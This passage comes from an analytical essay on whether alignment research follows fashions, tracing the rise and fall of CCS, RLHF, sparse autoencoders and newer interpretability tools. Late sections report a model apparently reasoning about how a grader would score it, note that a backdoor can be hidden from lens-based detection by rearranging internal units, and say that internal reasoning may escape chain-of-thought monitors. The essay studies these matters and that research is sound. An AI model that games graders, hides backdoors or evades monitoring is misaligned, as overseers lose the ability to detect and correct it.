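| 100 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 5 |

The exaggeration grows with the number of methods tested and shrinks as the tests become more precise. Halving the error usually takes about four times as much data.

Medical research has the same problem. In *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, Ioannidis (2008) simulated studies of a weak link between an exposure and a disease. The true odds ratio was 1.10, which means the odds of having been exposed were 10 per cent higher among people with the disease. Among the simulated studies that found a statistically significant link, the median odds ratio was 1.51 with 250 people in each group and 1.23 with 1,000. This inflation occurs when researchers report only results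 that pass a threshold and their studies are too small to detect the true effect reliably.

One of his real examples is a test that uses the activity of 70 genes to predict how breast cancer will develop. It was almost perfect in the first study and in a separate check on 19 patients. In a later study of 307 women, it identified 90 per cent of those whose disease went badly, but it also flagged 60 per cent of the others. The test had some value, but much less than the first results suggested.

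Researchers can also inflate a result through their choice of analysis. Ioannidis analysed one simulated set of 250 people in several defensible ways, for instance by excluding a few participants or reclassifying five doubtful cases, and got odds ratios from 1.48 to 2.88. An SAE researcher has similar freedom in choosing the model, the layer, the number of features and the test data. If she tries many combinations and publishes the best result, it will probably be inflated.

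But luck doesn't explain much of what happened to the three alignment methods. The proof against CCS doesn't depend on how accurately anyone measured its first results. Many companies have used RLHF successfully, which would be unlikely if the early results had been flukes. For SAEs, the better-documented problem is that they were compared with weak alternatives. Repeating the original experiment exactly would distinguish this problem from luck, because a lucky advantage should shrink, while an advantage over a weak alternative should stay the same. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for SAEs.

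### A field that outgrows a method

Suppose that 100 of a field's 1,000 papers are about a method one year, and 110 of its 1,500 papers the next. The number of papers about the method has risen by 10 per cent, but its share of the field has fallen from 10 to 7.3 per cent. This could happen without anyone abandoning the method, if the same people wrote 100 papers about it again and newcomers wrote 500 papers, of which only ten were about it.

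Growth in the field can also produce the rise. If a method keeps a 10 per cent share while the field grows from 200 papers to 1,000, the number of papers about it will rise from 20 to 100, although it is no more popular among researchers than before.

Interpretability as a whole was growing quickly, so a count of SAE papers from those years would exaggerate how much more attractive the method had become. But growth can't be the whole explanation. SAEs for language models were new in 2023, so their share of papers must have risen from almost nothing, and in 2025 experienced researchers publicly said they now expected less of SAEs. RLHF may appear to have declined when it hasn't, if human comparisons are a shrinking share of a growing total.

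### Endorsements and evidence

If researchers are herding, many should take up a method when a respected person backs it, even without new results. Good results from an unknown team should persuade them just as well if they are learning from evidence instead.

For all three methods, the most important endorsements and evidence arrived together. ChatGPT, Anthropic's large SAE study and Google DeepMind's announcement of March 2025 each provided both, and the proof against CCS also came from a prominent laboratory. The random-weights study of January 2025 comes closest to evidence without a famous name attached. Opinion seems to have turned only after DeepMind's announcement, but DeepMind had also tested the method on a practical task, so the timing may reflect stronger evidence as well as DeepMind's reputation.

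A cleaner test would need an event that removes a leader without providing evidence about the method. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) cites research on eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, their long-standing collaborators contributed less to the field, while outsiders contributed more and often took it in new directions. This suggests that leaders affect what other people study, although the collaborators may also have contributed less because they lost a laboratory or a grant. For alignment methods, the nearest equivalent would be a well-known researcher who changed topic for personal reasons, but nobody seems to have studied such a case.

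Economists can measure herding more directly because they have records of many separate decisions. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino fitted a model of herding to the trades in one company's shares during 1995. On days when some traders had new private information, an average of 2 per cent of those informed traders herded by buying and 4 per cent by selling. On a minority of these days the proportion was above 10 per cent. Alignment research has no comparable records. Papers appear months after people choose their projects, and projects abandoned early usually leave no public trace.

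### Work that continues after bad results

People may keep working on a discredited method for reasons other than herding. In the formula from Roberts and Weitzman, a bad result that lowers the estimated benefit from 5 to −5 does not justify stopping if finishing would cost 10 and the standard deviation is still 20. People may also continue because they believe in their own work. Ioannidis notes that even thoroughly refuted medical claims have supporters many years later.

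Leaving quickly doesn't rule out herding either, since a small amount of public news can end a simple information cascade. The order in which people leave is more informative. Researchers who respond to evidence should begin to leave after the first convincing negative result, whatever their colleagues do, while those who copy should wait until others have left.

The main negative results for all three methods have public dates, but there is no public record of when people started and dropped projects. Training programmes and funders presumably have dated applications that could fill part of this gap for SAEs. CCS had so few users that we might not learn much from the order in which they left. Work on RLHF continued because developers found it useful, so its survival is not evidence of herding.

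### Separate groups, same choice

Two teams introduced SAEs for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. Neither had time to copy the other's paper, which suggests they were responding to shared evidence rather than herding. People who joined in 2024 could see both papers and who else was joining, so the timing of the first papers helps explain how SAE research began but not why it became so popular.

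Even the first two teams had read much of the same research. Duede and Evans argue that scientists who share methods, data and colleagues become more confident in each other's results, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the results are right. The same applies to agreement about what to work on. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all used RLHF on language models before ChatGPT, but researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had written the 2017 paper together, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. There is no clear case of a second team choosing CCS independently.

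When people can't be fully independent, researchers can compare groups with more and less contact. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which people made decisions in turn, in either dense or sparse networks. Accuracy varied more in the dense networks, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points compared with 9.1 in the sparse ones. This fits herding, because people who see more of each other's choices should more often be right or wrong together. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for alignment research, for instance between people who work in the same building and people who work alone.

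The record of dissenters could also help show whether herding occurred. In the simple cascade model, people who make the popular choice are better informed on average than those who don't, because most of them have seen more earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this reverses when testing takes some effort and people see others' choices imperfectly. Dissenters have then run their own tests, while everyone else has copied a choice they may have misperceived. Early critics of SAEs seem right in hindsight, but we would also need to count the people who dismissed methods that later succeeded, and nobody has a list of them.

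### Private doubts

Asking researchers only whether they have private doubts about a method would not distinguish herding from exploration. People who are copying others may have doubts, but a sensible explorer may also expect to fail, because a 20 per cent chance of a very large benefit can be worth pursuing.

A better approach would be to ask each person how likely they thought the method was to work, how valuable they thought success would be, and whether they would have chosen it without knowing what anyone else was working on. Bikhchandani and Sharma say the lack of data on people's expectations is a main reason it is hard to separate the causes of herding in financial markets.

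Some doubts were recorded before opinion changed, including Bushnaq's about SAEs and Christiano's about RLHF, but there seems to be no comparable record for early users of CCS. Most of the other evidence is what people said afterwards, when it was easier to admit doubts and to believe they had always had them. Messages, project proposals and funding applications from before the change would be more reliable, but researchers would have to agree to share them.

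## What changes when a field is small and a few groups lead it?

Much of the evidence so far comes from large populations, such as American cancer researchers, physicists and stock-market investors. Technical AI safety is much smaller. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted the equivalent of 604 full-time staff at 67 organisations, about twice his estimate for 2022. The count covers alignment and related subjects such as AI security and tests for dangerous abilities. It seems to be the latest available. If the field kept growing at the 21 per cent a year he measured, it had the equivalent of about 770 full-time staff by late 2026.

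McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Readers replied that he had missed Chinese groups and many academics who don't call their work AI safety, and one said his own centre had about 18 people rather than 10. But the field would still be small if the true number were five times higher. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, put the faculty of American medical schools and academic medical centres at more than 200,000. In 1987 the National Institutes of Health had 648 oncogene projects, more than the number of people in technical AI safety in 2025.

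One team's decision therefore matters much more in AI safety. McAleese estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 safety staff, and the table shows what share of each group a team of that size would be.

| Group | People | Share that a team of 30 would make up |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that McAleese lists under interpretability | 122 | 25% |
| Technical AI safety | 604 | 5% |
| Eminent life scientists in the sample of Azoulay and colleagues | 12,935 | 0.2% |
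| American medical faculty | Over 200,000 | Under 0.02% |

More than half of the 67 organisations have five people or fewer, while the ten largest employ 48 per cent of the staff. Anthropic and Goodfire together account for 57 per cent of the people listed under interpretability. That figure is rough because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category, so he counts all of Anthropic's 40 safety staff as interpretability researchers and none of Google DeepMind's.

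There seems to be no similar breakdown of funding. Access to the best models is even more concentrated than staff, since only a company's own researchers can normally study the internal activity of its closed models. Outsiders who worked on SAEs therefore had to use open models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as the company's internal risk assessors have. The evaluators would use this access to check safety practices, not to test research methods.

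The leading researchers also know each other's work well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a shared list of research problems two months before DeepMind's announcement about SAEs. Its authors include critics of SAEs, such as Sharkey and Bushnaq, as well as Nanda of DeepMind and Lindsey of Anthropic.

### How a well-connected group can drop a good method

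Close contact among researchers spreads results quickly, whether they are good or misleading. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this effect using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse.

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about how likely the new method is to be the better one.
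2. She uses the new method if she puts that chance above 50 per cent, and the old one otherwise.
3. She gets results, which depend partly on luck. Only people using the new method learn anything about it.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the people she is in contact with, and then chooses again.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

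| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment she tries | Belief after everyone shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Each discouraging result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, about 1.94, and fall to 0.86 after two such results, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would show they are wrong. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried again. Two discouraging results in a row happen 16 per cent of the time.

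Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each, always with a new method that was better than the old one. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only her two neighbours' results, settled on the better method more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. He also tried every possible network of up to six people, and the best predictor of success was having a small share of the possible links. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six.

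Unlike people in an information cascade, everyone in this model uses the evidence she has, and nobody copies anyone else. The group fails because it stops getting evidence about a method once nobody uses it. A bad new method can't survive, because its users keep getting poor results until they give it up. The model therefore does little to explain why so many people took up SAEs in 2024, but it suggests that they may have dropped SAEs too soon.

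Ulcer research shows how long such a mistake can last. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly, and Robin Warren did not see it until 1979. Because the error came from Palmer's method, not chance, repeating his study with the same stain would not have corrected it. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that researchers kept testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task.

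### A narrow range of conditions

In Zollman's simulations the two methods were almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with other parameter values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

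A larger group also removed most of the ring's advantage. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting contact helps noticeably only when there are few researchers, each round brings little data, and the methods are hard to tell apart.

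Alignment has few researchers, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on the research question. DeepMind's test on harmful requests used thousands of prompts and gave a clear result, so researchers probably lost nothing by hearing about it quickly. They have much less data on whether SAEs can help people find model faults that nobody had thought of, so a few disappointing tests that everyone reads could lead them to abandon that work too early.

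But researchers drew different conclusions from the same results. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange with the DeepMind team that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten ordinary probes on its task, so he thought the result was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. A DeepMind researcher replied that members of his own team disagreed about how much this one test should count.

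Disagreement like this can protect a connected group. In a later version of the model, published in 2010, Zollman found that people with strong starting beliefs keep testing a method for longer after bad results. Rosenstock and colleagues think this is better than hiding results from each other, and also suggest requiring more data before a field accepts or rejects a theory. In another simulation they discuss, the ring does better when people try the option that looks worse 5 per cent of the time, but the fully connected group does better when they try it 35 per cent of the time.

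Too much stubbornness can also do harm. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, a review of such models, warns that anything that keeps rival approaches alive can delay agreement on a successful one. A modest amount of exploration avoids much of this harm, and DeepMind's researchers seem to have done some. Lewis Smith, first author on their negative results, later supervised an SAE project with Nanda.

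### Canons and stars in large fields

Large fields seem to have the opposite problem, in that their leading ideas are hard to displace. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject, they correlated the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and a correlation of about 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000.

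"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" suggests that readers who can't keep up with new papers rely on famous ones, and that when many new ideas arrive together, none can spread. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

If this applies to alignment, its leading methods should change quickly just because the field is small. A few hundred people can all read an important negative result within a week, since they don't have thousands of other results to read. Quick changes would then be normal for a field of this size, and poor evidence that its members are unusually prone to fashion.

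Some of the instability in small fields may be noise, though. If two papers average 12 and 10 citations a year, luck will often reverse their order in a given year, but it will almost never do so for papers that average 1,200 and 1,000. Small fields are also often young. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether new fields try many directions before they settle on a fruitful one and grow. They still find an effect of size after allowing for time, but say they can't rule out other causes.

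A field's leaders can also keep newcomers away. Azoulay and colleagues, whom Duede and Evans cite on the influence of leaders, studied what happened to subfields after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. In those subfields, the dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, relative to similar subfields whose leaders had lived. After five years, the increase had made up for the whole loss.

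Most of the growth came from people outside the subfield, who drew on different earlier work. The number of their papers that reached the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the stars, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

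After a star scientist's death, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if the star's collaborators were closely connected or the work relied on a narrow set of techniques. Interpretability in 2024 fits both descriptions, which suggests that a leader's departure might leave a gap that nobody fills. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Unlike a scientist's death, the DeepMind team's decision to cut back its work on SAEs also gave everyone a reason to avoid them. An outsider who had stayed away out of respect for the team would then have faced less competition, but would also have had less reason to work on SAEs.

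The medical comparison is closer in one way than the headcounts suggest, because most biomedical researchers also work in small, partly separate subfields. If a leader dies, however, thousands of trained biologists in neighboring fields could enter the subfield. For interpretability, the researchers in neighboring fields are machine learning researchers.

### From 20 papers to 12

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether interest in a method has fallen. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers about a method one year and 12 the next. This 40 per cent drop would look like a collapse on a graph.

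If papers appear independently at a steady average rate, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. For a fall from 20 papers to 12, that is √32, or about 5.7, so the fall of 8 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. If interest had not changed, 32 papers spread over two years would still show a fall at least this large about 11 per cent of the time.

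| Papers in the first year | Papers in the second year | Fall | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 60 | 36 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 120 | 40% | 4.5 |

The problem gets worse if someone checks many methods for signs of decline. With ten methods of this size and no real change in any of them, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will show a fall this large.

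Papers in a small field aren't independent, because one team may publish several from the same project. If each project produces four papers, the 20 papers come from five projects and the 12 from three, and the fall is only 0.7 standard deviations. One team that used to write eight papers a year could also account for the whole drop by moving to another topic, even if everyone else worked on the method as much as before.

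The evidence that expectations of SAEs fell doesn't depend on counts like these. But showing that less popular methods went through a boom and bust would require several years of data.

### Where alignment meets machine learning

Whether alignment counts as a small field depends on where its boundary is drawn. Its researchers use the same models and software as the rest of machine learning and publish at many of the same conferences. A method that safety teams have dropped can therefore keep spreading among people elsewhere in machine learning who adopt it for other reasons.

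Research on SAEs has continued to some extent since DeepMind cut back. Peng and colleagues presented their case for using SAEs at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, more than a year later. Negative results have also led to more research on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues, from HSE University and other institutions outside the large AI companies, mention the growing number of such results as a reason for their February 2026 study, which compared SAEs with random baselines.

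Safety teams did not stop completely either. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal findings from May, includes a study on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour. These examples show that work continued after March 2025, but we would need yearly counts to tell whether it was growing or shrinking.

A single curve could easily hide what happened. Suppose safety teams and other machine learning researchers publish these numbers of papers about a method:

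| Year | Safety teams | Other researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The safety teams' curve shows a clear bust after year 2, while the other researchers' curve rises steadily. Almost everyone who hoped the method would make AI safer has left, and others are using it for something else. Added together, the two curves form a plateau, which could be mistaken for the method settling into routine use. If Chu and Evans are right about large fields, the second group may also be slow to leave, because the best-known SAE papers could keep attracting citations long after their authors have moved on.

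Publication delays stretch the second curve further. Peng and colleagues first released their paper in June 2025, so anyone who dates it by the conference will place it about a year too late. Dating papers by their first release would fix this, but sorting them by group would be harder because many researchers belong to both groups.

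## What changes when experiments take days and the models studied are soon replaced?

News travels quickly in alignment partly because the field is small. Results also come quickly, since a researcher with a few rented processors can often test an idea within days. Testing a gene therapy, which treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, takes longer because researchers have to recruit patients and follow them for months or years.

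Gene therapy is one of the three hypes that van Lente and colleagues compared. Doctors gave the first approved treatment in September 1990. In December 1995 a National Institutes of Health panel reported that nobody had clearly shown a benefit to patients, although an advisory committee had approved more than 100 trials. The panel also criticised researchers for overselling their results.

| Approach | Launch | Public correction | Months between |
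|---|---|---|---|
| Search for human cancer viruses | 1964 | 1974 | About 120 |
| Gene therapy | September 1990 | December 1995 | 63 |
| RLHF | June 2017 | July 2023 | 73 |
| CCS | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 |
| SAEs | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 |

Alignment research doesn't always expose a method's limits faster than other fields do. Critics took ten months longer to set out the limits of RLHF in full than they took for gene therapy. CCS fell out of favor quickly, but the strongest argument against it was a mathematical proof, which doesn't depend on the speed of experiments.

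SAEs are the best case for comparing the time before a correction in months and in rounds of experiments. Suppose a gene therapy trial takes two years from plan to result, and an SAE experiment takes two weeks. Gene therapy researchers then had time for about 2.6 consecutive rounds before their correction, and SAE researchers had time for 39. The SAE correction came three and a half times sooner in months but took 15 times as many rounds. If it had taken only 2.6 rounds, it would have come in under six weeks.

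These durations are assumptions, and a clinical trial may teach researchers more than a single SAE experiment. Still, the comparison suggests that alignment experiments are much faster while the field's hype cycles are only somewhat shorter. With SAEs, most of the delay came from choosing what to test. Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests needed a few thousand prompts and an ordinary probe, and someone could have run a smaller version a year earlier.

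Gene therapy also had time to recover. American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 27 years after the first treatment, and the faulty genes had not changed in the meantime. An SAE, by contrast, is trained on one layer of one language model, and the developer may replace that model within a year.

### Faster testing and faster spreading

Quick, inexpensive experiments should help researchers drop bad methods, because failures show up sooner and there is little equipment to abandon. But they also provide the doable problems that attract newcomers, and let people adopt a method before anyone has checked it properly.

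Faster research reduces crowding only if testing speeds up more than adoption. Suppose one team starts using a method, the number of teams using it doubles every ten days, and a thorough test takes 30 days. Eight teams will be using the method when the result arrives. If free software halves the doubling time, there will be 64. If the test also takes half as long, there will be eight again, and they will have wasted less time if the method is bad.

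Free software usually speeds up adopting a method more than testing it, since anyone can download a tool and produce interesting examples in an afternoon, but a thorough test still takes much longer.

### Natural language autoencoders

Two tools that Anthropic released in 2026 show how fast this can now happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the first, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on 7 May. It resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but uses English sentences instead of a list of features.

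An NLA consists of two copies of the language model under study, one of them cut short. The first copy receives the model's internal activity at one token and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The score is 1 − (error / variance), so always guessing the average activity scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The copies first learned from summaries of the text the model was reading, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

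Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noted that nothing in this training forces the descriptions to be readable or true, so they looked for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers used this clue to find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

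They also edited a description of the model's activity partway through a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and converted the edited description back into numbers. Adding the difference to the model's activity changed the rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions often contained false details, such as quotations that were not in the text, so the researchers trusted general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recurred over several tokens.

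Other researchers responded within months. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who had independently invented a similar method, could use its descriptions to pick the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. In October, Šekrst and Geld (2026) made the same objection more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A false sentence can identify an activity as well as a true one, just as a wrong nickname can still pick out the right person. CCS had a similar problem, because its training penalty also failed to single out what researchers wanted.

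In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 steps. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps rebuild the numbers.

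SAE researchers had made a similar mistake in 2024. This time, Bazzani and Mossing, who had helped write the original paper, found the problem six months after launch. They also let NLAs read several layers at once and penalised false claims late in training, which improved most of the NLAs' test scores.

### The Jacobian lens and its revisions

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the second tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, on 6 July. The lens turns a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to output, now or later. To complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model has to work out that the planet is Mars, even if it never outputs the word. A good lens should show "Mars" partway through the model.

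An older tool, the logit lens, decodes activity from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. This fails if the layers store concepts differently. Suppose a model's activity were just two numbers, and its output stage decoded the first as "Mars" and the second as "boat". If a middle layer stored Mars in the second position, its activity might be (0, 3), and the logit lens would output "boat". The J-lens would first apply a matrix that swaps the positions, giving (3, 0), and output "Mars".

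In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues calculate this matrix as J = E[∂h_final / ∂h], where h is the activity at a middle layer and h_final is the activity at the last. It measures how much a tiny change in each number in h alters each number in h_final, averaged over 1,000 texts and over the current and later words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. When the researchers replaced one unspoken concept with another, the model's answer often changed to match. They acknowledged that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and that its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

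Neel Nanda received a draft of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper before publication and repeated some of its experiments on an open model with two trainees from the MATS programme. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had asked him to write, reports that 25 texts were enough for their main replication. For a model with 397 billion parameters, they calculated a J-lens from four texts in about an hour on eight processors. Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking, but less useful for confirming it.

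By August, other researchers had proposed fixes for both weaknesses. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extended the approach to concepts that span several tokens, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposed discarding the noisier parts of the average. By October, two more revisions had appeared.

| Tool | What its inventors changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *R-lens* | Simplified the calculation at steps where errors build up as it works back through the layers | After "sushi", "Japan" appears at layer 2 instead of layer 14; no gain on the smallest models, larger gains on bigger ones |
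| J++ lens | Added the R-lens correction, grouped similar activity, calculated a matrix for each group and gave noisy groups little weight | Shows unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier lens |

Some people worked on more than one of these projects. Camila Blank, a trainee who had worked on Nanda's replication, published a collection of R-lenses for others to use. Kola Ayonrinde led the J++ project in Anthropic's fellowship programme with Jack Lindsey, who had worked on the original lens. The J++ lens took about three months to arrive, less time than many journals take to review a paper.

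In November a group from two universities used the J++ lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the weights of altered models with those of the original and used the lens to turn the differences into words. A word naming the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, and the J++ lens gave a better ranking than the logit lens in all 12. But the group had to know the right word to score the method, and they found that someone could hide a backdoor by rearranging the model's internal units.

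### An early bandwagon or ordinary improvement?

The J-lens has both parts of Fujimura's standardized package, a theory and a routine tool. The theory is that models have something like the shared mental workspace some neuroscientists attribute to people, and outsiders can download the tool. *jspace-lenses* supplies lenses made in an open replication, and Petrowitsch and colleagues list five follow-up papers besides the J++ lens.

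The sequence also looks like ordinary improvement. Gurnee and colleagues had said the early layers were noisy, the R-lens reduced the noise, and the J++ lens built on the R-lens. Its inventors compared each revision with its predecessors. There is also little sign so far that laboratories have committed staff positions or large budgets to the lens, and a bandwagon requires more commitment than trying a free tool for an afternoon.

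The R-lens tests resemble those in the original J-lens paper, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose the J++ lens's weights so that it would show unspoken steps in tasks whose answers they knew. This is a reason for caution, because a lens could keep improving on such tasks without helping anyone find a fault in a new model.

Results from more practical tasks are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a specially trained model would write a particular marker. The lens scored 0.531 with Anthropic's list of words and 0.717 with a broader list, where 0.5 is guessing. A reader of Nanda's review used the lens to try to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, but the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

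*J-Lens*, a report by a self-described beginner, found that the new lens performed worse than the logit lens at every layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 layers of a larger one. This is weak evidence about modern models, because GPT-2 is old and small and the logit lens works unusually well on it.

A fairer test would be to plant faults in several models and give auditors transcripts alone, transcripts with the J-lens, or transcripts with the J++ lens. If auditors with the J++ lens found the most faults, the revisions would be real improvements. If they found no more than the others, but researchers kept adopting the lens and publishing new versions that scored better on the usual tests, this would repeat what happened with SAEs in 2024. Showing herding would also require finding out whether the newcomers would have chosen the lens without knowing how popular it was.

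### A habit of self-criticism

Chris Potts, the Stanford critic of Cammarata's essay, thinks interpretability researchers agonise over their methods and minor setbacks more than anyone else in AI. He contrasts them with researchers on post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Those researchers carried on without declaring a crisis when reports suggested that some of their supposed breakthroughs came from test questions leaking into the training data. Potts would like the rest of AI to be more introspective.

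If he is right, interpretability may look more prone to fashion partly because its researchers admit disappointment in public. Nanda explained his team's change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after announcing it online. Anthropic also invited criticism of the J-lens before releasing it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote outside commentaries on the work. The first describes several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to questions.

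But Potts also recalls that most criticism of SAEs had little influence until influential people within the SAE movement agreed with it, and that opinion then swung much too far. He isn't neutral, since he helped create a test on which SAEs did worse than simple methods. His comparison with the rest of AI is also an impression. Someone could check it by counting how often researchers in each area publish negative results about their own earlier methods.

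### When the problem changes

A method can also lose favour because new models pose a different problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Nanda argues in his review that this works because hard tasks require more steps than a model can do internally, so it has to write some of them down. As models improve, they can do more steps without writing them down, including the steps that safety researchers most want to see.

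If this continues, monitoring written reasoning will become less useful, even if all the research on it was correct. Tools that read internal activity will become more useful, which was one reason for Anthropic's new priorities in December 2026. Bazzani and Mossing report, for example, that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs suggested the model was thinking about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. The J-lens could become less useful for a similar reason. Nanda warns that if developers train models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, the models' concepts may drift away from the directions that correspond to words.

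Models of research fashion don't properly account for this cause. In a simple cascade, a method is good or bad from the start. In Zollman's model, researchers learn about a fixed success rate, and in the hype cycle a technology only becomes more mature. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch come closest in their 1992 paper, with a variation in which the better choice can change at random. They show that a small chance of change can make behaviour swing often, but don't consider new problems that arise because the thing under study has changed.

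When a method does worse on a new model, retesting it on the old one can show whether the problem has changed or the original claim was wrong. Suppose a method found 80 of 100 planted faults in a model from 2025 but finds only 30 in its successor. If a more careful test on the old model still finds 80, the original claim was right and the problem has changed, but if it finds only 30, the claim was wrong. Researchers can run this check on open models, which stay available, but outsiders may lose access to a company's older closed models.

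New models can also make a test obsolete. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could reveal information about a text, such as the writer's native language, that Qwen3-8B had encoded but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 can infer and report much of this from the text, so an NLA has little left to reveal. Researchers would need new tests for the stronger model, so a fall in the use of the old ones wouldn't mean they were bad.

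### AI agents and the choice of methods

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, shorten the steps further. Nanda reports that a coding agent reproduced the J-lens "pretty well" from the paper alone, although people still had to check that it had set up the tests correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and agents with NLAs found the cause more often than those with other tools. Both were substantial research tasks, but people had chosen the method and the question.

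It isn't clear whether AI agents will widen the range of methods that researchers try. They make it easier to test an unpopular idea or to build the strong baselines that SAE researchers often left out. But many teams use the same few agents, which were trained on much of the same literature and may recommend the same method to everyone.

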